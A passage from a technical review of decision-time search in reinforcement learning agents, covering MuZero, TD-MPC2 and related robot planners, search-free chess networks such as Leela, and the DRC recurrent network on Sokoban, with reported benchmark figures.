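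The main difference seems to be that MuZero trains its policy to copy the search, whereas TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions that the value function rates highly. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that on hard tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid or dog run, TD-MPC2's policy struggles to improve while its planner keeps performing well. The paper's agent, BMPC, is built on TD-MPC2 but trains the policy to imitate the planner.

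Imitation appears to remove most of the loss. On six control tasks where the agent sees only images, Spieler and Behnke found that BMPC averaged 504 with its planner and 487 without it. On one of these tasks, a version of Acrobot with less sparse rewards, the policy did as well alone (292) as with planning (287). So MuZero's heavy dependence on search in Acrobot may have more to do with that agent and the sparse rewards than with the difficulty of controlling a pendulum. The BMPC comparison uses different tasks from the TD-MPC2 comparison, and fewer of them, so it can't show exactly how much of the improvement is due to imitation.

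Planning can still greatly improve a policy that imitates a planner. Spieler and Behnke gave trained BMPC agents a different planner, which improves a few action sequences by following the gradient of predicted return. This raised the score on a humanoid reaching task from 2,117 to 4,348, but reduced success at pressing a button from 100% to 67%.

Planning can do more harm than that when added to an agent designed without it. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent with a similar network that learns a model but acts from its policy. TD-MPC2 did better with planning on 11 of 12 DeepMind Control tasks, while MR.Q did worse with the same planning procedure on all 12. The agents' models were about equally accurate. Planning also changed the experience from which the agents learned, so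 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching planning on or off after training. But MR.Q without planning averaged 0.84 on DeepMind Control and TD-MPC2 with planning averaged 0.78, so the size of an agent's loss when planning is removed is a poor guide to how good an agent without planning can be.

Even agents that do plan vary widely in how much planning they need. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) could keep performance close to that of the full search with 3.3% of the original search budget for some combinations of agent and task, but needed 80% for others.

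## Why more search adds little to a trained MuZero agent

A trained agent can also search more than it did in training. This should correct smaller mistakes in the policy, as long as the values in the tree are right, because Grill and colleagues showed that a longer search depends less on the policy prior. In the earlier two-action example, the better action would have to be worth about 0.2 more for a search of 50 simulations to overturn the policy's preference, but only 0.06 more for a search of 625.

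Hamrick and colleagues gave their fully trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, roughly 12 to 62 times as many as in training, on every task except Go. On these seven tasks, search at the normal budget had added 7.4 points to the score of the policy alone. Raising the budget to 625 lowered the score by a median of 4.7 points.

The table shows the rank correlation between each task's score and the number of simulations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score always rose with more simulations, and −1 that it always fell. In the last column, the search used the real game simulator instead of the learned model.

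| Task | Learned model | Real simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 (not significant) | 0.48 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.76 |
| Hero | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |

As the search budget grew, performance with the learned model clearly improved only in Acrobot and Sokoban, where the gains were small, and it got worse in Minipacman. Performance can correlate strongly with search budget even when the gain is tiny. The Sokoban agents already solved 96% of levels at their normal budget, so they could gain at most four percentage points. Some of the budgets were smaller than the one used in training, so part of an upward trend may only show that too little search is harmful.

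The main possible reasons the extra search did so little are that the policy already chooses what a longer search would choose, that the learned model is wrong, and that the value function is wrong about actions the policy rarely takes.

### A policy that has already absorbed the search

MuZero trains its policy to copy the search, so a longer search may change little once the policy is well trained. Turning search off reduces performance only slightly on most tasks, which is consistent with this explanation.

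Results from robot control also suggest that planning adds less when the policy is already good. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* measured how much the TD-MPC2 planner improves on its own policy by taking the estimated value of the planner's chosen action sequence and subtracting the average value of the sequences the policy proposed. On Walker Run, where the policy alone did about as well as the planner, there was little left to improve. On Humanoid Run and Dog Run, where the policy had learned much less, the difference kept growing during training.

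Extra search helps an agent far more when it has no trained policy to guide it. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested planners without such a policy on tasks such as Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. It reports that a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and 67.4% with a wide one, although both searches scored their candidate plans the same way.

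But absorption can't explain why Minipacman's score fell. A search that agreed with the policy would have left the score unchanged, so something in the search was wrong. Absorption also fits Ms. Pacman badly. The score there more than doubled when the search used the real simulator, so the policy clearly hadn't learned everything a search could find.

### Errors in the learned model

Errors in the learned model don't seem to be the main obstacle, because scores rose only slightly when the search used the simulator instead. Most tasks improved as the search budget grew, but Hamrick and colleagues found that the median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 points at each of 25, 125 and 625 simulations.

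Two tasks stand out from that median. In Minipacman, the trend changed from downward to upward, which is good evidence that model errors had caused the decline. In Ms. Pacman, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but part of the gain came from information the agent wouldn't normally have. Ghosts are edible for a limited time, and searching inside the simulator reveals exactly when that time ends, which the agent can't tell from its last four frames.

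MuZero's model has a particular reason to be unreliable away from the agent's usual behaviour. Its training follows an idea called value equivalence, under which a model only has to give the right values and can get everything else wrong. For a policy π and any function v that assigns values to states, the one-step update is

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Here r is the reward and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if its r and p give the same result as the real ones for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models qualify as the sets grow, until only the true environment is left. A small model can therefore be good enough for a few policies and useless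 for others.

Suppose the delivery robot has always turned left. A model that is perfect for the left corridor and predicts nonsense for the right one would give the correct value for everything the robot has done, but the robot couldn't use it to decide whether to turn right.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far this problem goes. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the real rewards r with the model's predictions r̂:

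error = | Σₖ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₜ₊ₖ |, with k running from 0 to h − 1

This leaves out the value head, so any error comes from the model itself. The error was close to zero at short horizons h but grew as h increased, even when the model predicted the results of the agent's own behaviour. It grew even within the 5 or 10 steps that the model had learned to predict, so predicting beyond that range isn't the only problem.

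He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later policies. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because a search can't find a better policy if its model undervalues that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the five-step horizon was too short for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

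To see what this does to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts, which estimate a leaf's value by taking random actions inside the model and adding up the rewards. They ran the search once with the policy prior and once with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability:

| Task | Learned model with uniform prior | Learned model with policy prior |
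|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than with the true model | Beats the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Doesn't beat the policy alone |

The policy prior saves time, and it evidently also keeps the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that futures simulated under the policy prior had smaller errors than those simulated under the uniform prior.

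The complete failures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary MuZero agent. The model is least accurate for random actions, and the Lunar Lander search looked up to 128 steps ahead with a model trained to predict 10. Ordinary MuZero stops at the leaf and uses the value head to estimate the value there.

### What the imagined states look like

The model's errors are hard to see in MuZero's hidden states. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder alongside MuZero to turn those states back into boards and game screens for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

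In the board games, the decoded pictures stayed accurate for the first few imagined moves and were blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures got worse faster, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout, which was sometimes missing even from the decoded picture of the current frame. Some of these mistakes may come from the decoder, since it could fail to extract information that the hidden state contains.

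A Gomoku search tree also contained impossible positions, such as a stone on an occupied point or moves after someone had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the predicted values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The model can therefore predict who won even when it no longer represents the board accurately.

MuZero can tolerate some bad values because it averages them. If an action's true value is μ and simulation i has an error δᵢ, the average after n simulations is

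Q = μ + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ

Averaging over more simulations tends to cancel out errors that go in both directions, but it doesn't reduce a bias that every simulation shares. Guei and colleagues found signs of both kinds of error. In Go, averaging the values along 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much smaller error than using a single value. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the values were consistently too high or too low. A shared bias does no harm if it shifts every action's value equally, but it can change the agent's choice if it affects some actions more than others.

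Guei and colleagues' agents played better with more simulations in Go and Gomoku. Pong scores stayed the same because the agents already played almost perfectly. Breakout and Ms. Pacman scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors caused this, but they didn't repeat the test with a real simulator, so the model, the value head or both could be responsible. Their Ms. Pacman agent also scored only about 4,500, compared with about 45,000 for the one Hamrick and colleagues tested.

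When Hamrick and colleagues trained their model to predict what the agent would see, the model became slightly more accurate, but the contribution of search barely changed.

*λ-models* (2023) showed that training the model and values together, as MuZero does, can also give biased results in random environments, even if the true environment is among the models the agent could learn. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) traced a bias of this kind to stochastic models, which sample one of several possible next states.

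Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a position worth 0 or one worth 10. A correct stochastic model samples one of these positions independently of which one really occurred, so its squared error is 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 50 on average. A model that always predicts a position worth 5 has an error of 25, so minimizing this error favors it over the correct model. The same mismatches also pull the value function's estimates for the two positions towards each other, although search depends on the difference between them.

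Voelcker and colleagues corrected the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions. With MuZero-style training, this clearly improved performance on simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference on dog tasks. Standard MuZero avoids this bias because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give correct expected values one step ahead in a random environment. So the random movement of Minipacman's ghosts doesn't by itself explain why the model misled the search in that game. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable model.

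### Errors in the value function

Even with a perfect model, search adds little if the value function misjudges the states it reaches. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior, passed the highest value up the tree instead of the average, and chose the action with the highest value. When the search used the simulator instead of the learned model, the value function was the only learned component that affected its choices.

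Performance fell sharply with any amount of breadth-first search, whether the agent used the simulator or the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to evaluate each one once, but picking the action with the highest value was much worse than following the policy.

Value errors are especially damaging when the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose it has five actions. The policy's preferred action is worth 0.7, and the value function estimates it correctly. The other four are each worth 0.5, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each of the four has a 16% chance of looking better than 0.7, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. The agent would therefore choose wrongly about half the time, even though the value function doesn't overestimate on average.

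Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the values are least reliable for actions the policy rarely takes. This makes sense because the agent has seldom experienced what follows those actions.

An ordinary MuZero search uses a policy prior and averaging, which reduce the effect of these value errors, so the collapse doesn't show how much they harm such a search. But a very large search comes closer to choosing by value alone, so the errors could do little damage at 50 simulations and much more at several thousand.

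Robot-control agents can have very large value errors. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned. The estimates were too high by 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% on a task with a simulated dog, and 2,159% on a humanoid running task.

Lin and colleagues attribute the value function's overestimation to the difference between the planner and the policy. The planner chooses the moves during training, so the agent seldom reaches the states the policy alone would reach. If the value function overestimates those states, the agent doesn't gather the experience that would correct the error. Training the policy to stay closer to the planner's actions greatly reduced the overestimation, and average scores on a set of humanoid tasks more than doubled.

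Planning a few steps ahead guarantees little protection against value errors. Lin and colleagues show that planning H steps ahead reduces the effect of these errors to at most γᴴ⁻¹ times what it would be if the agent acted greedily on the values. With γ = 0.99 and TD-MPC2's three-step plans, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

The errors don't always go in the same direction. Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2 underestimated values in their tests. When they trained it without planning, it predicted almost the same value for every episode. Training with the planner greatly reduced the errors, probably because the planner tried a wider range of actions.

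*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* gives more direct evidence that poor value estimates can limit a planner. On Dog Run and Humanoid Run, guiding TD-MPC2's planner with a better policy didn't improve scores unless the agent also used that policy to learn its value function.

### Searching in unfamiliar mazes

To see whether search helps in new situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them in new ones. Some of the new mazes came from the same random generator as the training mazes, and one was made by hand with a different style of layout.

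With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations in both kinds of new maze, and then scores dropped sharply. With the simulator, which is a perfect model, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, and scores didn't start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Model errors therefore explain why scores fell so early with the learned model, but not why they eventually fell with the simulator too. The only other learned parts that could have caused that later fall are the value function and the policy prior.

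Even with the best simulator search, these agents performed far below agents trained directly on the type of maze in the test. Hamrick and colleagues point out that planning is an awkward route to generalisation because the search relies on the policy and values, and suffers too when they don't carry over to a new situation. If they do carry over, it is unclear how much the agent needs the search.

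These results are especially relevant to how much agents rely on their caches, because even extra search in a new situation couldn't make up for poor stored knowledge. But the rules and rewards stayed the same, and the evidence comes from one small game.

### Which explanation fits which task

These explanations are closely connected because an agent learns its policy, model and values from the same experience. All three tend to be accurate in familiar situations, so search finds little that the policy would have missed. Search could help more in unfamiliar situations, but the model and values it relies on are least reliable there.

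Absorption best explains the Cheetah and Humanoid results. In both tasks, the policy alone does nearly as well as it does with search, and extra simulations with the learned model had no clear effect. Absorption also explains much of the Sokoban result, although search at the normal budget still solves many levels that the policy alone fails. This leaves very few unsolved levels for a larger search to fix.

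In Minipacman, the evidence suggests that model error caused the decline, since using the simulator reversed it. The learned model also seems to limit performance in Ms. Pacman, but it is impossible to tell how much the simulator helped by predicting better and how much by providing hidden information about the ghosts. The Hero results remain unexplained, because scores showed no clear trend with either model and varied widely between agents.

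Value errors explain why search needs the policy to guide it and why even a perfect model eventually stops helping in new mazes. But the breadth-first test differs too much from normal MuZero to show that these errors caused the 4.7-point loss.

Acrobot and Go are exceptions to the general pattern. In Acrobot, the agent's policy is poor without search, and its scores rose with the search budget. Hamrick and colleagues didn't test Go with larger budgets, but Schrittwieser and colleagues and Guei and colleagues both found that trained Go agents kept getting stronger with more search.

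## Where search at decision time still pays

Switching search off lowered MuZero agents' scores by a median of about ten points across eight tasks, but by much more in 9×9 Go and Acrobot. Programs for full-size Go and chess also depend on search far more than that median indicates, as do some robot controllers.

### Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program from which AlphaZero and MuZero descend, gives the starkest example. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered the trained program in a tournament both with and without search. It reached 5,185 Elo when it searched for five seconds per move, and 3,055 when it played the move its policy rated most probable. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 210,000 against the version with search.

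Using only its cached policy, the raw network came within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and beat the European champion in 2015. Adding search to the network still raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds, then let it search for up to 10 seconds. It kept getting stronger over that whole range, and it did as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the real rules. Across 57 Atari games, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, twice the number used in training, then levelled off or fell a little. The gains in Go were larger than those in Ms. Pacman and lasted throughout training, so Schrittwieser and colleagues conclude that models help most in "precision planning domains".

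They suspect that the model is less accurate in Atari. That can only be part of the explanation, because Hamrick and colleagues gained a median of just 2 points when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. The policy also plays Atari well on its own, so search has less to correct.

Chess offers a recent measurement over a very wide range of budgets. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days and tested it against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine:

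| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches add 798 rating points, enough to score about 99% against the raw policy. Each further tenfold increase adds less, but even the last one gives a 69% score against the version with a tenth as many searches. The network trained with 300 to 800 searches per move, so most of this range is outside what it learned to imitate.

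This network looks especially dependent on search for two reasons. It is small and had little training, so its policy has more mistakes to correct. Braun's search also uses the real rules and the true result whenever a line of play reaches the end of the game, so finding checkmate adds information that wasn't in the cached policy.

### Trading training for search

If search corrects a policy's mistakes, a better-trained policy should need less search. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players each place stones to try to connect opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single node.

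Since 15 is about 10^1.18, the search an agent needs for a fixed strength follows

search compute ∝ (training compute)^−1.18

Doubling the training therefore cuts the necessary search by a little over half. An agent that needs 225 units of search would need 15 after ten times the training, and 1 after a hundred times. Training happens once, while search uses compute on every move, so it makes sense for an agent that will play many games to rely on its cache.

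Well-trained agents still benefit from search. The trade-off between training and search holds strength constant, so an agent that gets the extra training and keeps its old search budget is stronger than either alternative. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes, in a review of AlphaZero results on board games, that additional search improved play at every checkpoint of training.

According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Jones found that Elo grows with the logarithm of training compute, and Neumann and Gros then found similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago. Braun's table shows how Elo changes with search for one chess network, and it suggests that the Hex exchange rate between training and search won't hold everywhere. If Elo grows steadily with the logarithm of training compute, a constant exchange rate requires every tenfold increase in search to add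 the same number of Elo points, but in the table the gain falls from 469 to 137.

### Chess networks that play without search

Several groups have tried to build chess programs that play without search. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate the value of each legal move and play the one with the highest estimate, which amounts to looking one move ahead. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the network's rating depends greatly on its opponents. It reached 2,895 in blitz games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 in a tournament against chess engines.

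The strongest of these networks, by their account, comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does. Its policy learned to copy the visit counts of a tree search, just as MuZero's does, and it plays at about 2,374 Elo from a single pass. That is a remarkable amount of skill to store in weights. But its accuracy falls steadily as the winning line gets longer:

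| Moves to forced checkmate | Solved in full without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The network does worse on longer mates partly because it has to find a correct move at every turn, but the individual moves also get harder to find. If the later turns of a long mate are as easy as the shorter mates in the test, the network finds a correct first move 94% of the time at three moves from mate, 83% at four and 75% at five.

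When the network chose the wrong move on a large set of tactical puzzles, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time. Search should fix these mistakes most easily, because it visits moves with a high prior early.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to fix them by training the network further through self-play without search instead. In about 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% and playing strength by at most 17 Elo. A much longer run might do better. They also trained a version only on puzzles, which solved 96.8% of them but lost 258 Elo, so the cached policy's puzzle accuracy is a poor measure of how well it plays chess.

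### Looking ahead inside the network

Some apparent cached skill may be planning that the network does between input and output. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in Leela's network, which represents the best moves of later turns while choosing its current move. Particular attention heads (components that pass information between squares) help it do so.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the computation through an entire Leela network. They broke each layer's activity down into simpler features, such as "an enemy rook covers this square", then switched features off one at a time to see which ones changed the probability of a given move. They call the features that matter for a move, together with their effects on one another, the move's pathway.

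The network's top two moves had largely separate pathways. On average, the pathways shared 7% of their most important features, and under 2% in positions where the network strongly favoured one move. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by an average of 67%, and features on the other pathway by 1.8%.

In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives that move only 28.8% and a quieter pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues copied the "enemy rook covers this square" feature onto the mating square, the queen move fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network takes defenders into account. When they removed the feature for White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, the queen move rose to 90.6%. The network had computed enough to find the mate but didn't choose it, which they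 attribute to its giving too much weight to defence.

Sandmann and colleagues (2025) had seen something similar in a smaller Leela-style network. According to Miłosz and colleagues, the middle layers of that network often find the winning move, but the final layer replaces it with a safer one. Counteracting that bias restored most of the suppressed wins.

How much of this is planning depends on the definition. Working on several moves in parallel resembles the first stage of a search, generating alternatives. But most of the features that Lin, Jin and colleagues describe concern the current position, such as which piece attacks which square. In one of their additional cases, they recovered the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported, though a single case is weaker evidence than a count over many positions. Little in the separate pathways resembles a comparison of imagined outcomes.

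Still, the results change how to interpret "policy only" scores, because Leela's 2,374 Elo without search reflects both stored knowledge and whatever calculation fits into one pass through the network. Nobody has separated their contributions. That calculation is limited because a pass runs through the same number of layers in every position, so the network can't compute for longer when a position is hard.

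Training can also deliberately build in look-ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trained a chess network to predict how the game would continue as well as its next move. This agent was 653 Elo stronger than a network that predicted only the next move, and 542 stronger than an agent that ran 100 simulations of tree search. Tree search raised one network from 1,075 to 1,186 Elo, but a better one only from 1,467 to 1,469. Braun's network gained 798 points from the same number of simulations, so that number alone is a poor guide to how much search helps. The paper's explanation is that tree search needs a robust value model and a careful balance between policy and values.

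### Adding a planner to a frozen policy

In continuous control, where an agent sets forces or joint positions instead of choosing from a short list of moves, how much better an agent performs with planning than with its policy alone depends heavily on how the policy was trained. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, removing the planner reduced TD-MPC2's performance far more than that of agents whose policy had learned to imitate the planner.

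Those agents had all trained with a planner. In 2026, researchers instead studied the effect of adding planning to a finished policy with frozen weights.

The largest gains come from Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents had learned from a fixed set of recordings to travel to any goal in a maze. They were reliable over short distances and got lost over long ones. The planner breaks a long journey into short ones:

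1. It picks a sample of states from the recordings to serve as points on a map.
2. It turns the agent's own value function into a distance. If the agent loses 1 point per step until it arrives, a goal d steps away has the value V = −(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ), so d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V). With γ = 0.99, a value of −50 means a distance of about 69 steps.
3. It makes long hops very expensive. A hop of length x costs x if it is shorter than a limit τ, and x · 1000^(x/τ) otherwise. One hop of length τ therefore costs 1,000 times as much as two hops of half that length.
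4. It finds the cheapest route, and keeps giving the policy the farthest point on that route that is within reach.

The results below are success rates in the largest mazes for HIQL, one of the five kinds of agent they tested:

| Robot and recordings | Policy alone | With graph search |
|---|---|---|
| Point, short fragments | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Four-legged robot, short fragments | 1.4% | 78.6% |
| Humanoid, short fragments | 4.4% | 78.1% |
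| Humanoid, longer journeys | 16.0% | 85.3% |
| Four-legged robot, longer journeys | 65.0% | 65.8% |

The planner succeeds where the policy fails, even though it gets its distances from the agent's existing value function. It can do this because the stored values are accurate for nearby points, though very inconsistent for distant ones. A direct trip should never be longer than the same trip with a detour, but the value function's estimates violated this rule by more than 570 steps on average across all distances. For points within the planner's distance limit, the violation was at most about 3 steps. The search therefore uses only short hops and adds up their estimated distances instead of relying on long-range estimates.

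Unlike the policy, the planner can use the recordings while it acts, and some of the gain may come from that extra memory. When straight-line distances replaced the learned values, the four-legged robot still succeeded 60% of the time on the short-fragment task.

*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added planning to frozen policies that control several agents at once, in simulated robots, small StarCraft battles and a simple world of moving particles. At each step, the policy proposes eight joint action sequences and a learned model predicts the outcome of each. The agents carry out the first action of the sequence with the best prediction, then plan again.

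Planning beat the policy alone in 26 of 30 settings, with an average relative gain of 22%. One setting with a very large gain raises that average, so the 26 wins are the more reliable result. Planning also beat a random choice among eight proposals in 23 settings, which shows that the model's ranking helped. The gains were largest where the policy had much room for improvement and the model ranked outcomes reliably, and close to zero where the policy had little room to improve. In eight of nine tasks, the relative gain was larger for policies trained on poorer data.

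A large robot policy gave the opposite result. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited Cosmos Policy, a video-generating model adapted to control a robot. It predicts actions, future images and values together. The researchers saved the state of a simulated kitchen task at many moments, had the policy propose eight candidate actions at each, and ran every candidate from the saved state to see whether the robot went on to succeed.

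Picking the candidate with the highest predicted value did 1.66 percentage points worse than picking one at random. One task, turning on a stove, accounted for much of the shortfall, but picking by predicted value still did worse than chance with that task excluded. Even selecting by the candidates' actual outcomes gained only 1.40 points, with an interval that included zero. In 82% of the saved states, all eight candidates led to the same outcome.

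The design of the test partly explains this. Each candidate controlled the robot for only 16 steps before the ordinary policy took over for the rest of the episode. A clumsy first movement rarely matters if the robot has hundreds of steps to recover. A planner that controlled the robot for the whole episode might improve the results more.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault in the simulator that fed corrupted images to the robot without raising an error. It affected fewer than 1% of episodes when the policy acted alone and up to 65% under one computationally heavy planning method. They removed it before their comparison. Anyone who missed the fault could easily have blamed planning for failures caused by the corrupted images.

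### Language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are a loose parallel, since they can answer immediately or write out their reasoning first. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* describes an experiment in which two iterations of training improved the model's answers without search, and search at answering time still produced significant gains in both iterations. MuZero shows the same pattern in Go. The paper cautioned in early 2025 that there was little evidence of an exchange rate like the one in Hex for language models, and that the experiment hadn't varied the size of the model or the amount of search.

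The parallel between MuZero's tree search and a language model's written reasoning is weakest when each is removed. Without the tree, MuZero still has a policy network that already worked as a separate part. Written reasoning comes from the same weights as the answer, and it may compare alternatives or merely justify an answer the model would have given anyway. A model that has always reasoned before answering also hasn't been trained to answer immediately, so a drop in its score would reflect both the lost computation and the missing training.

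### What predicts a gain

A simple formula helps to sort these results. Take a state with two options, one of which is worth Δ more than the other. If the policy picks the better option with probability p, and the search picks it with probability q, then searching in that state gains

(q − p) · Δ

Search at decision time is worthwhile when the agent often reaches states where the choice of action matters, the policy often chooses the wrong action there, and search finds the right one more often than the policy does.

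Search at decision time helps more when a task requires precision. In Go and chess, many positions have only one or two good moves, and the opponent tries to steer the game towards positions where the policy makes mistakes. In the kitchen tasks, Δ was zero in most states because any reasonable movement worked.

**Irreversibility** makes Δ large. In chess a lost queen is gone, and in Sokoban a box pushed into a corner is stuck, so correcting a few moves can decide the whole game. Search is less useful when the agent can recover from its mistakes.

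**An undertrained policy**, which means a low p, seems to be the most dependable sign of a gain from search. It fits Braun's small chess network, TD-MPC2's policy on hard tasks, and the multi-agent policies that learned from poor data. But a low p isn't enough, because the agent's values and model usually come from the same training, and if they are just as poor, q will be low too.

The effect of **distribution shift** is the hardest to predict for this reason. An unfamiliar situation lowers p, which should make search more valuable, but it can lower q just as much. Search seems to work well when a situation combines familiar parts in a new way, but poorly when the parts themselves are new. Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman agents gained very little from searching with their learned model in new mazes. The graph search gained a great deal on journeys that no recording contained in full,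 because every short hop was familiar. Opryshko and colleagues found no such benefit in robot-arm manipulation tasks with goals outside the recorded data.

It is sometimes possible to tell whether a plan will help before the robot moves. Opryshko and colleagues propose checking the longest hop on the planned route. If even that hop is short, the policy can probably manage every part of the route, and the plan is likely to help.

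## Sokoban agents that improve when given time to think

The DRC is a recurrent network with no model of Sokoban and no built-in search, so researchers have tested it by varying how long it runs before the agent moves.

### How the DRC works

Guez and colleagues built the DRC from standard components. At game step t, an encoder turns the picture of the level into a grid of numbers, eₜ, that keeps the layout of the board, and passes it to a stack of D ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM layer has a memory that it learns to write to, keep and erase, and a ConvLSTM layer has a separate piece of that memory for each square of the board.

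At each update, a layer changes its memory c and its output h:

c′ = k ⊙ c + w ⊙ u

h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here u is the new content, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gates k, w and o set how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it writes, and how much it passes on. The layer computes u and the gates from the encoded picture, its own previous output and the output of the layer below, using only a 3×3 patch around each square. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it uses the top layer's previous output instead.

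One pass through all D layers is a tick. If s stands for the memories and outputs of every layer, and f_θ for one tick with trained weights θ, then a whole game step is

sₜ = f_θ( … f_θ( f_θ(sₜ₋₁, eₜ), eₜ) … , eₜ), where f_θ appears N times.

Every tick uses the same weights and the same picture, and starts from where the last one ended. A DRC(3,3) runs three ticks through three layers, which makes nine layer updates per move. A final block then turns the result into a policy and a value. The state sₜ carries over to the next game step, so the network can continue a computation while the agent walks.

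Each layer update uses only a 3×3 patch, so detailed information spreads by about one square per update, or about nine squares per game step. A shortcut also gives every square board-wide averages and maxima, but these don't include positions. Working out a long route may therefore take more than one game step.

Guez and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic method, which learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. After an action aₜ, training moves the policy's weights in the direction

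(gₜ − vₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ)

where gₜ is an estimate of the return that followed and vₜ is the value the critic predicted. If the action turned out better than predicted, it becomes more probable. Nothing here requires the network to predict the next position or imitate a search. But training does send its corrections back through 20 game steps of memory, so it can reinforce a computation that only pays off several moves later.

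### How well it plays

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with six other networks on Sokoban levels that none of them had trained on:

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, keeps the board layout | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Very deep, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Fewer layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Imagines futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
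| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, flattens the board | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Shaped like a classic planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with planning built into their design all did worse than a plain CNN, although I2A had solved 90% of levels in its original, somewhat different setup. Recurrence alone isn't enough, since the LSTM that flattened the board solved only 74%.

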